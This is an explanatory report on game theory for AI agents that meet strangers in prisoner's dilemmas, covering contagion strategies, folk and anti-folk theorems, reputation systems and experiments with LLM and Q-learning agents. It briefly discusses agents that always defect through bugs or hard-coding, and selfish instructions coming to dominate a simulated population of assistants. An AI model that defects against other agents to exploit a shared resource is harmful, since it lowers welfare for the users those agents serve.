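# Cooperation and strategy inspectability among AI agents in random matching

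## Prisoner's dilemmas between strangers, and what it means to inspect a strategy

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions for someone else, whom economists call its principal. Agents in the economy, which Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh survey, will often deal with other principals' agents that they have never met and may never meet again. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case in which many assistants built on large language models (LLMs) share an online service that slows down when requests pile up. Each assistant can use the service without restraint for its own user, or hold back to keep it fast for everyone. The assistants are anonymous, have no way to agree on limits, and act too often for users to approve each step.

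Holding back hurts the assistant that does it and mostly helps the others. The prisoner's dilemma reduces this problem to two players, and game theorists have long asked when such players cooperate. Software raises a newer question, because a program's decision rule is text that another program may be able to read before it acts.

### The donation game

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T, two cooperators get R each, two defectors get P each, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets S, with T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (T beats R, and P beats S), yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds the condition that R exceed the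 average of T and S. Without it, players who meet repeatedly could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

The donation game is the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates incurs a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a player who defects does nothing. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) calls it the benchmark for work on how cooperation evolves. The average payoff per interaction equals (b − c) times the rate of cooperation, so payoffs can be converted into percentages of cooperative acts.

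| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | b | b − c | 0 | −c |
| b = 2, c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b = 3, c = 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Adding the same number to every payoff does not change how choices compare, so the payoffs (3, 2, 1, 0) are a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. The payoffs (3, 2, 0, −1) are a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. Many conditions for cooperation depend on the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b, which is one half in the first game and one third in the second, so a result for one may not hold for the other. Not every prisoner's dilemma is a donation game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 against a cooperator but by only 1 against a defector, while in a donation game it always lowers it by c.

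### Why defectors take over among strangers

Under random matching, every agent plays each round with a partner drawn at random from the whole population. Everyone therefore has the same probability of meeting a cooperator, which equals the share of cooperators in the population.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only one in the one-shot donation game. Evolutionary stability is a stricter test of whether a population that all plays one strategy can keep out a few newcomers playing another. It can if the resident strategy earns more against itself than the newcomer earns against it, or if those two payoffs tie and the resident earns more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. Defection meets the first condition because a defector among defectors earns 0, while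 a lone cooperator earns −c.

Stability of this kind leaves open how a population gets anywhere. Replicator dynamics fill the gap with a rule of motion, in which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. Let x be the share of unconditional cooperators, and let everyone else always defect. A cooperator receives b with probability x and always pays c, so it earns bx − c. A defector earns bx. The defector is ahead by exactly c, at every value of x. The population average is (b − c)x, and the share of cooperators changes at the rate

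x' = x[(bx − c) − (b − c)x] = −c x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so the share of cooperators falls towards zero from any starting mix. The benefit b does not appear in the equation, because defectors receive it as often as cooperators do, so raising b does not slow the decline. With c = 1, a population that starts with 99 per cent cooperators has only 1 per cent after about 9.2 units of time, and its average payoff falls from nearly b − c to nearly zero.

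A defector's lead over a cooperator is slightly larger in a small population. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) finds that the lead among N agents is c + b/(N − 1). The extra term arises because no agent plays against itself, so a defector has one more cooperator among its possible partners than a cooperator has. With 20 agents and b = 3, c = 1, the lead is about 1.16 instead of 1.

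This baseline depends on defectors being present and on random matching. Replicator dynamics cannot create a strategy that is absent, so a population of pure cooperators stays that way until a defector appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which players on a square grid met only their neighbours. With payoffs of 1.2, 1.1, 0.1 and 0, cooperators and defectors continued to coexist, although defection still had the higher payoff in every encounter. Raising T from 1.2 to 2.8 let defectors take over the grid.

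The derivation also allows only two strategies, and neither depends on the partner. Julian Garcia and Arne Traulsen, whose work appears in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of Cooperation and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argue that the outcomes of cooperation models depend on which strategies a research field habitually includes.

### A shared future, or knowledge of the partner

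If two players stay together, they can make cooperation conditional. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's last move. If the pair meets again after each round with probability w, two players using tit for tat earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each on average. A player who always defects against tit for tat earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Always defecting therefore earns less against tit for tat than playing tit for tat does when w > c/b. With c = 1, w must exceed 1/2 if b = 2 and 1/3 if b = 3.

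This mechanism cannot operate among strangers. Every partner is new, so every round is a first round, and tit for tat cooperates in first rounds. It therefore behaves exactly like an unconditional cooperator and declines at the same rate.

*Evolution of Cooperation*, a biological model of kinship and reciprocity, suggests that knowing enough about a stranger can replace the expectation of meeting again. In this model, w is the probability that a player already knows its partner's strategy. A reciprocator refuses to help a partner it knows to be a defector and helps when it does not know. In a population of reciprocators, a defector receives help only when its partner does not know its strategy, so it earns (1 − w)b on average, while a reciprocator earns b − c. Reciprocators therefore resist invasion when w > c/b, the same threshold as before.

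Meeting the threshold keeps cooperation stable only where it is already established. In a population of defectors, a lone reciprocator helps whenever it fails to recognise its partner and loses (1 − w)c on average, so universal defection is also stable for any w below 1. The model assumes that getting this knowledge doesn't reduce an agent's payoff and that it is always correct; much of the difficulty with AI agents lies in these two assumptions.

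### What one agent can learn about another

Inspectability is how much of an agent's decision rule others can learn before they act, and how difficult that is. At the lowest level, an agent learns nothing about its partner. It may remember how earlier strangers treated it, but it cannot link those experiences to its current partner.

A record of a stranger's past acts gives a conditional cooperator more information. In *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (2016), two players are drawn at random from a large population, and only one of them, the donor, decides whether to help. A conditional cooperator helps only if the recipient has a good reputation. Such a record describes how the recipient behaved towards other partners in other situations. Unless it also shows who those partners were, an agent that refused to help a known cheat may have the same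 record as one that refused to help an honest partner.

Source code is a different kind of evidence because it fixes what the agent would do in situations that have never come up. That makes it useful for commitment, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or carries a penalty. A commitment helps only if others believe it, and a partner that can read the code has reason to believe it, provided that the same code is what runs. Program equilibrium depends on this kind of access. In such an equilibrium, each of two programs can read the other, and neither owner gains by submitting a different one.

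Most real cases probably fall between a record and the full code. An agent may know which model its partner runs on, have a short description of the partner's policy, or make a guess that is right more often than chance. The transparency level is the fraction of uncertainty about the partner's program that such a signal removes, from 0 for a useless signal to 1 for complete disclosure.

A strategy can also be readable by its developer but hidden from the agents it meets. Willis and colleagues had each LLM describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a short Python program, partly so that developers could read and test strategies and reject dangerous ones before release. They also assume that users can tell each other which model they use and how well it performs, but not which strategy it follows, because the strategy is usually opaque even to the user who deployed it.

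### Running, reading and making readable

Running a strategy uses computation each time the agent acts. For an LLM, this computation is naturally measured in tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads or writes. In the experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) charged agents one unit of currency per token of output.

The reading cost is the computation or payoff an agent gives up to predict its partner from the partner's code or description. The 2016 reputation model includes a similar but simpler cost, in which a conditional cooperator gives up β of its payoff for information about the recipient. When everyone cooperates and checking seems least needed, that player earns β less than one who helps without checking, so the payoffs favor not checking.

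Predicting an agent's behavior can take a lot of computation even when its strategy is simple and the tester has complete access to it. Willis and colleagues mapped their strategies by testing each one against every possible course of play by its opponents in a four-player game of seven rounds. That gave 5,461 situations per strategy, and they simulated each course of play 30 times because some strategies act partly at random. The 20-round games in the rest of their study would have about 367 billion situations per strategy. Reading a strategy's code may well be quicker than testing it, though how much quicker depends on the code.

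Making a strategy readable has disadvantages for the agent's owner. Publishing the code may give away trade secrets or show a rival where the agent is weak. Writing the strategy in a form that others can analyse may exclude better strategies that are harder to analyse. The owner also gives up the chance to revise the strategy, so that what a partner read is still true when the agent acts.

These costs need not rise and fall together. An LLM agent that writes out its reasoning at length costs more to run and may be easier to follow, while heavily compressed code can be cheap to run and extremely hard to read. Different parties also bear these costs. An owner has a reason to make its agent readable only if partners treat the agent better in return, and partners have a reason to read it only if what they learn could change what they do.

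### What selection means for AI agents

The replicator equation can also be applied outside biology. For AI agents, selection represents how developers release new versions and withdraw old ones, and how users copy the set-ups that bring good results and drop the rest. Hammond and colleagues distinguish this from training, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's parameters, which they compare to the development of a single organism. They compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, ban or copy to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces.

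Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that copying leads to replicator dynamics if each player compares itself with a randomly chosen other and, when the other earned more, adopts its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Willis and colleagues use a similar rule for a simulated population of 512 users, in which the chance of copying rises with the payoff gap along an S-shaped curve. In their larger groups, selfish instructions came to dominate and collective welfare ended up low. Users in that simulation copy a choice of model and a collective or selfish attitude, but not the strategy itself, so a user who copies a successful neighbour gets another program of the same general kind, which may behave differently.

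Selection can also work on agents that are unaware of it. Pilgrim and colleagues had populations of 20 agents solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, each with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Agents were never told the payment rule and received no feedback. When wrong answers were fined, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. When tokens cost money and errors were not fined, average output fell from 309 to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent.

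In that second case, the market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. Accuracy fell because it is correlated with length in this model (0.82 across agents). A control group without selection drifted towards longer and more accurate answers, though not significantly over ten runs, so the rewording cannot explain the collapse. The experiment tested one model on one kind of sum, and the agents did not interact, so it does not bear directly on cooperation. But it shows that charging for one trait can change another that nobody was watching, and readability could be such a trait.

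AI development differs from biological evolution in several ways. Genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas a developer, or an AI system that designs its successor, can deliberately change almost everything in one step. Improvements acquired in use can also go straight into the next version. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models this inheritance of acquired improvements as a separate channel to see how it alters the speed of adaptation.

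*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models directed redesign by replacing random mutation with a branching tree of designs, in which each program proposes its successors and humans allocate computing power among them. Fitness in this model is the computing power a program's descendants receive. It doesn't necessarily rise over time and can fall to zero, but it converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program keeps some minimum chance of producing a faithful, locked copy of itself. The model assumes that a program's fitness doesn't depend on which other programs are present, whereas an agent's payoff in the donation game depends on whom it meets. Selection lowers the average payoff in that game even when every copy is perfect.

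The last difference is that people do much of the selecting. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses a distinction between breeder scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment without that control. Agents that serve many principals seem to sit between the two, because each user acts as a breeder on a small scale but nobody controls reproduction across the whole population.

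That matters for the baseline. If a single authority ranked agents by the combined payoff of both partners in each encounter, a cooperator would outscore a defector by b − c instead of trailing by c. The equation would become x' = (b − c)x(1 − x), and cooperators would take over. Separate principals have no reason to score this way, since each keeps only its own agent's payoff.

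## Cooperation when agents know nothing about the stranger they meet

Tit for tat fails among strangers because the agent that suffers a defection never gets to retaliate. Later partners could punish the defector instead, which is called community enforcement, but they cannot recognise the defector and have no record of what anyone did before. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) constructed an example in which a community sustains cooperation even though each agent knows only its own experience.

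### How a defection spreads

The example relies on a contagion strategy. An agent cooperates until a partner defects against it, then defects against everyone from the next round on. An agent that has defected also keeps defecting.

Suppose agent A defects on agent B. B does not know who A is and will probably not meet A in the next round, so B defects on its next partner, C, while A defects on someone else. Those two partners then start defecting as well, which makes four defectors, then about eight, then about sixteen. After enough rounds, almost every partner A meets will defect, even though nobody is looking for A. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe the defections themselves as how news of a defection spreads, which is why the strategy needs no messages.

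A mean-field approximation, which replaces random quantities with their averages, shows how fast this happens. Let u be the share of agents that have neither defected nor met a defector. An agent stays in this untouched group only if its next partner also belongs to it, so the share squares each round. In a population of N agents with one initial defector, the share after t rounds is

u(t) = (1 − 1/N)^(2^t) ≈ exp(−2^t/N).

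With N = 1,000, about 36 per cent of agents are still unaffected by the defection after 10 rounds, and 1.7 per cent after 12. After 13 rounds, the expected number of unaffected agents is below one. With a million agents, this takes about 24 rounds. No strategy could spread the news much faster, because the number of agents that know of a defection can at most double each round.

### How patient agents must be

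The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later. It can also stand for the probability that the agent plays another round, in which case the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ).

In the donation game, an agent that always cooperates among cooperators earns (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that starts defecting earns b from each untouched partner and nothing from the others, so it earns roughly

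b × [u(0) + δu(1) + δ²u(2) + …].

If the untouched share stayed at 1 for T rounds and then dropped to 0, cooperation would be worthwhile when δ^T ≥ c/b. For a pair that stays together, T = 1, which gives the tit-for-tat threshold from the previous section. For 1,000 strangers, T is about 9.6. With c = 1, the full sum gives a minimum δ of about 0.93 when b = 2 and about 0.89 when b = 3.

For a million agents with b = 2, the minimum is about 0.965, so the expected number of rounds has to rise from about 14 to about 28 when the population grows a thousandfold. This agrees with *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994), which found that contagion does not require excessive patience.

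### Why an agent must be willing to pass the punishment on

The threat works only if B defects after A has defected on it. B might prefer to accept the loss and keep cooperating, since defecting would speed up a collapse of cooperation that will hurt B too.

Suppose defection has reached only A and B so far. If B defects in the next round, four agents will usually be defecting afterwards. If B cooperates once more, only three will. By cooperating, B gives up c and delays the collapse of cooperation by log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 of a round. That delay is worth at most about 0.415b, even to a very patient B, so B prefers to defect when c/b is above 0.415. With b = 2 and c = 1, B prefers to defect however patient it is. With b = 3 and c = 1, a very patient B prefers to cooperate to slow the spread, so A has less to fear from defecting in the first place.

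This calculation fits a result in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, where Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) find that, for very patient players in large populations, contagion is an equilibrium in a game like this one only if c/b is at least some constant below 1. With 1,000 agents and b = 3, the approximation gives a range of discount factors from about 0.89 to 0.97, since agents are too impatient to cooperate below that range and too patient to punish above it.

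Ellison's version avoids the upper limit by letting punishment end. Agents watch a public random signal, such as a number drawn each round, and all return to cooperation when it takes certain values. A shorter punishment leaves B less to lose by spreading it and makes mistakes less harmful. Ellison showed that cooperation can survive small random errors and remain nearly efficient, whereas Kandori had worried that a little noise would destroy it.

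### The folk theorem

A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain, in equilibrium, essentially any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves one for players who never learn whom they meet.

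The assumptions about the game are weak. Some pairs may meet more often than others, and players may have different payoffs. The players need no records, messages or public random signal. They can still communicate through their choices to cooperate or defect. The stage game, meaning the game each pair plays in a round, only has to satisfy "full dimensionality", which roughly means that players' payoffs can vary independently of one another.

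The theorem also assumes that every player is rational and everyone knows it, and that the population is fixed while δ approaches 1. These two conditions matter more for AI agents than the earlier ones. The theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation in particular, because universal defection is also an equilibrium of the same game.

### The anti-folk theorem

Ellison noted that a single "crazy" player who always defected would defeat contagion strategies. Sugaya and Wolitzky studied a model in which each player is either rational or a commitment type that always defects, and nobody knows how many commitment types there are. They proved that cooperation among anonymous players in this model vanishes as the population grows, no matter how patient the players are or what strategies they use.

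In the donation game, an agent who helps gives up c so that its partner gains b. When agents are anonymous, a rational agent and a defector receive help equally often, but only the rational agent gives up anything to help others. If a rational agent earns b − c per round, a defector in the same population therefore earns about b. A rational agent can imitate a defector, and to everyone else the population then looks as if it contained one more agent committed to defecting. To deter this, one additional defector must on average reduce cooperation by a fraction of at least c/b.

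With b = 2 and c = 1, one more defector has to halve the amount of cooperation to deter others from defecting too. Agents could achieve this at a single threshold, for instance by cooperating when the population has up to ten defectors and stopping at eleven. But if there could just as easily be eight defectors or fifteen, one more rarely crosses the threshold. Halving cooperation for every defector deters imitation however many there are, but leaves almost no cooperation once there are ten.

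Sugaya and Wolitzky turn this into a bound. Let U be the average payoff of rational agents as a fraction of what full cooperation would give them. For the donation game their result simplifies to

U ≤ (b/c) × Δ.

Δ measures how easy it is to notice one extra defector. It is the total variation distance between the distribution of the number of defectors and the same distribution shifted up by one. A value of 1 means that an extra defector can always be detected, and a value near 0 means that it almost never can. If each agent is a defector with independent probability ε, then Δ is roughly 1/√(2πε(1 − ε)N), which falls towards zero as N grows.

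Suppose 1 per cent of agents are defectors on average and b/c = 2. Rational agents can then get at most about 25 per cent of the full payoff in a population of 1,000, and at most about 2.5 per cent in a population of 100,000. Contagion strategies get much less than this, because a single defector eventually ends all cooperation. The probability that a population of 1,000 has no defectors is about 1 in 23,000.

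The folk theorem still holds because Deb and colleagues assume a fixed population with no commitment types, while Sugaya and Wolitzky allow commitment types and let the population grow. Sugaya and Wolitzky's result depends more on uncertainty about the number of defectors than on the number itself. They conjecture, but do not prove, that if everyone knew that exactly n of the N players always defect, patient players could cooperate again, even without knowing which players those are, because an (n + 1)th defector would eventually reveal its presence.

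One response is to deal with fewer strangers. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that an agent's opportunities to trade grow in proportion to its group, so agents in small groups trade less. Under contagion strategies, the best group size is then about 1/ε, or 100 agents when 1 per cent are defectors. A group of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no defectors. For the best strategies that remain stable whatever the number of defectors, they calculate that the best group size is about b/c times 1/ε, but they only conjecture that such strategies exist.

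### When agents can recognise each other

When agents can identify their partners, they can punish defectors individually. In the simplest arrangement, an agent stops cooperating only with partners that have defected on it, so one defector does not disrupt cooperation among the others. But in a population of N, a given pair meets only about once every N − 1 rounds. The arrangement therefore works only if (1 − δ)N is small, which means that agents must expect to play for many more than N rounds.

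Agents could cooperate with less patience if others also punished defectors, but the others would have to learn who defected. Without messages, each agent learns only whether its current partner cooperated in each round. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that agents need at least about √N rounds to collect enough information this way. When (1 − δ)√N is large, cooperation disappears even if identities are visible.

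Messages make cooperation much easier. Each agent can keep a blacklist of known defectors and swap blacklists with its partner before they play. News of a defection then spreads exponentially, as defection itself does under contagion, but agents also learn who defected. Cooperation becomes possible when (1 − δ) log N is small, provided that messages are long enough to hold the list.

| Setting | Cooperation possible | Cooperation ruled out |
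|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, all known to be rational | (1 − δ) log N small | (1 − δ) log N large |
| Anonymous, unknown number of defectors | small groups only | N large, for any δ |
| Identities visible, no messages | (1 − δ)N small | (1 − δ)√N large |
| Identities visible, messages allowed | (1 − δ) log N small | (1 − δ) log N large |

Leaving constants aside, agents in a population of 10,000 must expect to play about 9 rounds where the requirement is log N, 100 where it is √N, and 10,000 where it is N. For agents without messages, the results do not settle whether cooperation is possible when the expected number of rounds is between √N and N.

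### How much information a large group needs

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) treats the amount of information players receive as a separate quantity, K. Its setting differs from random matching. All players are rational, each player's action sometimes goes wrong by accident, and everyone sees the same public signal after each round. K measures how much that signal reduces uncertainty about what the players just did.

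If (1 − δ)N/K is large, players do little better than if they ignored the future. If (1 − δ)N log N/K is small, a folk theorem holds. Apart from a factor of log N, the possibility of cooperation therefore depends on players' patience relative to the information available per player. Ignoring constants, a marketplace of 10,000 agents with K = 100 would need agents that expect to play for at least roughly 100 rounds.

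Random auditing, in which each round's public signal reveals the actions of a few randomly chosen players, is enough for the positive result. The number of players audited is proportional to K. Monitoring only the group's total output and punishing everyone when it falls too low works far worse, because the patience required grows almost exponentially with N. One player's defection hardly changes a noisy total, so only a very large collective penalty could deter it.

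### What people and learning algorithms do

Experiments can show whether players reach the equilibria that the theorems identify. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, tested Kandori's idea with 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The payoffs were 30, 20, 10 and 0 cents, equivalent to a donation game with a benefit of 20 cents and a cost of 10, plus 10 cents for each player. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9. In one treatment, students kept the same anonymous partner until the game ended, then started a new game with someone else. In the other, they met a randomly chosen partner every round.

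Duffy and Ochs checked that contagion strategies were an equilibrium for these payoffs in every group of up to 30, and their groups had 14 or 6 members. The students did not play that equilibrium. These are the cooperation rates in the groups of 14:

| | First round of first game | First half of session | Second half of session | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners | 48.2% | 46.2% | 63.4% | 54.9% |
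| Random partners | 42.9% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |

The first-round rates do not differ significantly, so the gap came from experience. Groups of six with random partners cooperated no more than groups of 14, although the effects of a defection should reach the defector sooner in a small group. When Duffy and Ochs switched groups from fixed to random partners halfway through, cooperation collapsed almost at once, and it recovered quickly after the opposite switch. Average cooperation was still below 20 per cent when students were told what their partner had done in the previous round, or what the partner's last pair had earned on average.

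Players committed to defecting may explain part of the collapse in cooperation. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked each student how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before the student would too. Between 21 and 50 per cent of each group answered that they would never cooperate, and these students later defected in 98.6 per cent of rounds. Even in the group with the lowest share, three of the 14 players would never cooperate, enough to set off a contagion of defection in the first round. The remaining students wanted, on average, eight of the other 13 to cooperate first. The experiment did not vary the number of committed defectors, so it cannot show how much of the collapse they caused.

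The closest comparison for software is *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper from the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE). It studies Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table estimating the long-run payoff of each action after each possible outcome of the previous round. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate, sometimes tries the other, and adjusts the estimate after seeing the payoff. The payoffs were 25 for mutual defection, 50 for defecting on a cooperator and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The researchers varied the payoff for mutual cooperation, R (32, 40 or 48), and the discount factor (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95).

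In most of the study, the same two algorithms trained together throughout. In a stranger-matching treatment, the researchers put ten algorithms in a group and gave each a new random partner after every repeated game. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. The algorithms that cooperated mostly learned grim trigger, which cooperates until either player defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

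This is a milder test than its name suggests, because partners changed only between games. Players could still punish a partner's defections within a game, as in Duffy and Ochs's treatment with fixed partners. Students in that treatment cooperated in more than half of all rounds with a continuation probability of 0.9, whereas the algorithms' cooperation rate at δ = 0.9 stayed below 10 per cent for every value of R. Kasberger and colleagues point out that groups of ten also trained for longer, which may account for some of the difference from their two-algorithm results. The study doesn't show how such algorithms would behave with a new partner every round, and a Q-learning table is far simpler than an agent built on a language model.

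### Faulty and hard-coded AI agents

An AI agent can become a commitment type without anyone intending harm. Its developer may have hard-coded it never to give anything away, or a bug may stop it from delivering its side of every exchange. The anti-folk theorem applies whatever the cause, even if other agents meet few such agents. It is enough that their number is uncertain and that the population is large and anonymous. Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof also allows for agents committed to other fixed rules, as long as some may always defect.

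The steep decline in the bound depends on agents failing independently, but agents that run on the same model may fail together. Suppose every agent works unless a bad update turns all 300 agents on one model into defectors. The number of defectors is then either 0 or 300, and one rational agent that starts defecting makes it 1 or 301, so Δ equals 1 and the bound no longer rules out cooperation. Real populations probably have both kinds of fault, and a modest number of independent faults is enough to hide a deliberate defector.

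Occasional failures are closer to the random errors that Ellison considered. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that even these make cooperation harder, though they say this may matter only in very large populations. If every agent has a fixed chance of defecting by accident in each round, cooperation without messages is impossible when (1 − δ)N^(1/4) is large, even with visible identities. At N = 1,000 the fourth root is 5.6, which is less than log N, so the result adds no requirement beyond what contagion already needs.

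Contagion also deters defection less when some agents always cooperate, perhaps because their developers trained them to be accommodating. Suppose these agents make up a share s of the population. Once defection has spread to everyone else, a defector still collects b whenever it meets one of them, so it earns sb per round on average. Cooperation would have earned it b − c. If s is at least 1 − c/b, defection is profitable however patient the agent is. That threshold is one half when b = 2 and c = 1, and two thirds when b = 3 and c = 1.

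An operator of an agent marketplace could respond by keeping groups small, or by giving agents lasting identities and a way to exchange blacklists. Identities help only if an owner cannot relaunch a blacklisted agent under a new name. However, commitment types can sometimes help cooperation. In a model by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin, where agents see some of a partner's past actions, a few defectors can make cooperation more stable, because a past defection is then evidence about the agent that committed it.

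## Cooperation when agents see a few of the stranger's past actions

If agents can see how a stranger treated its earlier partners, they can refuse to help a defector and still cooperate with everyone else. Third parties who know that an agent helped others then help it in return, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. The anti-folk theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to agents that cannot tell a defector from anyone else.

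### Image scoring and standing

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated players who see a very simple record of each other's past actions. In each round, a randomly chosen donor decides whether to help a randomly chosen recipient. Every player has a public image score, which starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. Each player's strategy is to help only recipients whose score is at least some threshold k.

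In one simulation, 100 players started with random thresholds and averaged 2.5 interactions each per generation. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, every player had the threshold k = 0 after 166 generations. Players with this threshold help newcomers and anyone else whose score is not negative. When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Discriminating players drove out defectors, but once the defectors were gone, unconditional helpers did just as well as discriminators. The share of unconditional helpers could therefore grow by chance until there were enough of them for defectors to exploit and return.

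Cooperation also depended on what share of the players saw each act. With about ten onlookers per interaction, cooperative strategies averaged 90 per cent of a population of 20, 47 per cent of a population of 50, and 18 per cent of a population of 100. In a simplified model, where a player's image is good or bad depending on its last act as donor, Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation can be stable only if q, the probability that a donor knows the recipient's image, exceeds c/b, as in the first section's model of reciprocity. Players must also expect to play more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds. With b = 2 and c = 1, that means more than three rounds if donors know every recipient's image, and more than eleven if they know only 60 per cent of images.

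Image scoring is flawed because punishing a defector spoils the punisher's own record. Suppose everyone else in the simplified model discriminates and knows every image. A player that refuses to help a defector saves c but has a bad image until it next acts as donor. On average, it is a recipient once in that time and loses b, so refusing leaves it b − c worse off than helping. Those who refuse to help the punisher then spoil their own images too.

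Standing rules fix this by taking the recipient's reputation into account. In the version that Robert Sugden (1986) and Kandori studied, everyone starts with a good label and loses it only by defecting on a partner whose label is good. An agent can therefore refuse to help a bad partner and keep its good label. But whether A's refusal to help B was justified depends on B's label at the time, which depends on how B treated C, and on C's label. A public registry could keep track of all this, but an agent that has seen only two or three of a stranger's past actions cannot work out whether a refusal was justified.

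### A small sample and a few commitment types

In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) studied what agents can achieve with such a small sample. Agents in an infinite population play a prisoner's dilemma with a new random partner each round, and care only about their long-run average payoff. Before playing, each agent sees k actions drawn at random from its partner's past, and can base its choice only on how many were defections. A small share ε of the population are commitment types, and Heller and Mohlin look for equilibria that survive as ε shrinks towards zero.

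Heller and Mohlin scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l. A player therefore gains g by defecting against a cooperator and l by defecting against a defector. They call a game offensive if g is greater than l and defensive if l is greater than g. In a donation game, g and l both equal c/(b − c), which is 1 when b = 2 and c = 1, and 1/2 when b = 3 and c = 1.

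Even a few commitment types undermine earlier ways of sustaining cooperation. Contagion fails if even one agent always defects. In 2010, Satoru Takahashi proposed a different mechanism, called a belief-free equilibrium, in which future punishment exactly cancels the gain from defecting. Agents are then always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to reward good records and punish bad ones. But with commitment types, a bad record is evidence that the partner will defect now. This changes the gain from defecting whenever g and l differ, so agents can no longer be indifferent after every record.

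Heller and Mohlin show that universal defection is the only equilibrium in offensive games, however many actions agents see. An agent's record depends only on how often it defects, so it will defect where it gains the most from doing so. In an offensive game, it gains the most against partners who are likely to cooperate, which are those with clean records. Partners then treat agents with clean records worse than agents with bad ones, and an agent that always defects does best. The proof requires only the mild condition that some commitment type behaves differently from the other agents. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the first section form an offensive game, with g = 1 and l = 0.5.

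### The mix that sustains cooperation

In defensive games, agents gain most from defecting on likely defectors, so they have a reason to punish partners with bad records. If they see at least two of a partner's past actions, they can sustain full cooperation in essentially one way. Everyone cooperates when the partner's sample shows no defections and defects when it shows two or more. When it shows exactly one, a share q of agents defect and the rest cooperate.

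The share q cannot be zero, because an agent could then defect occasionally and a partner's sample would almost never include two of its defections. It also cannot be one, because each defection appears in the samples of k future partners on average, and if all of them responded by defecting, defections would multiply until cooperation collapsed. So q must be between zero and one, and it must leave an agent that sees one defection indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

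A worked example in *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), a later posting of the same paper, has k = 2, g = 1 and l = 3. The commitment types cooperate or defect with equal probability. Suppose they make up 1 per cent of the population.

- An agent sees a clean sample about 98.25 per cent of the time, one defection 1.5 per cent of the time, and two defections 0.25 per cent of the time.
- When it sees one defection, its partner is a commitment type with probability 1/3, and so defects with probability 1/6.
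- Defecting on that partner gains 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3 on average.
- Two future partners will see this defection on average, and each responds by defecting with probability q. Each such response costs the agent l + 1 = 4, so the expected loss is 8q.

The gain equals the loss when q = 1/6. Normal agents then defect in about 0.5 per cent of their encounters. Everyone who meets an agent that always defects sees two defections, and that agent earns nothing from normal agents. The mix also corrects itself, because when too few agents punish a single defection, those that do earn more than the rest and their share grows. When too many punish, they earn less than the rest and their share shrinks.

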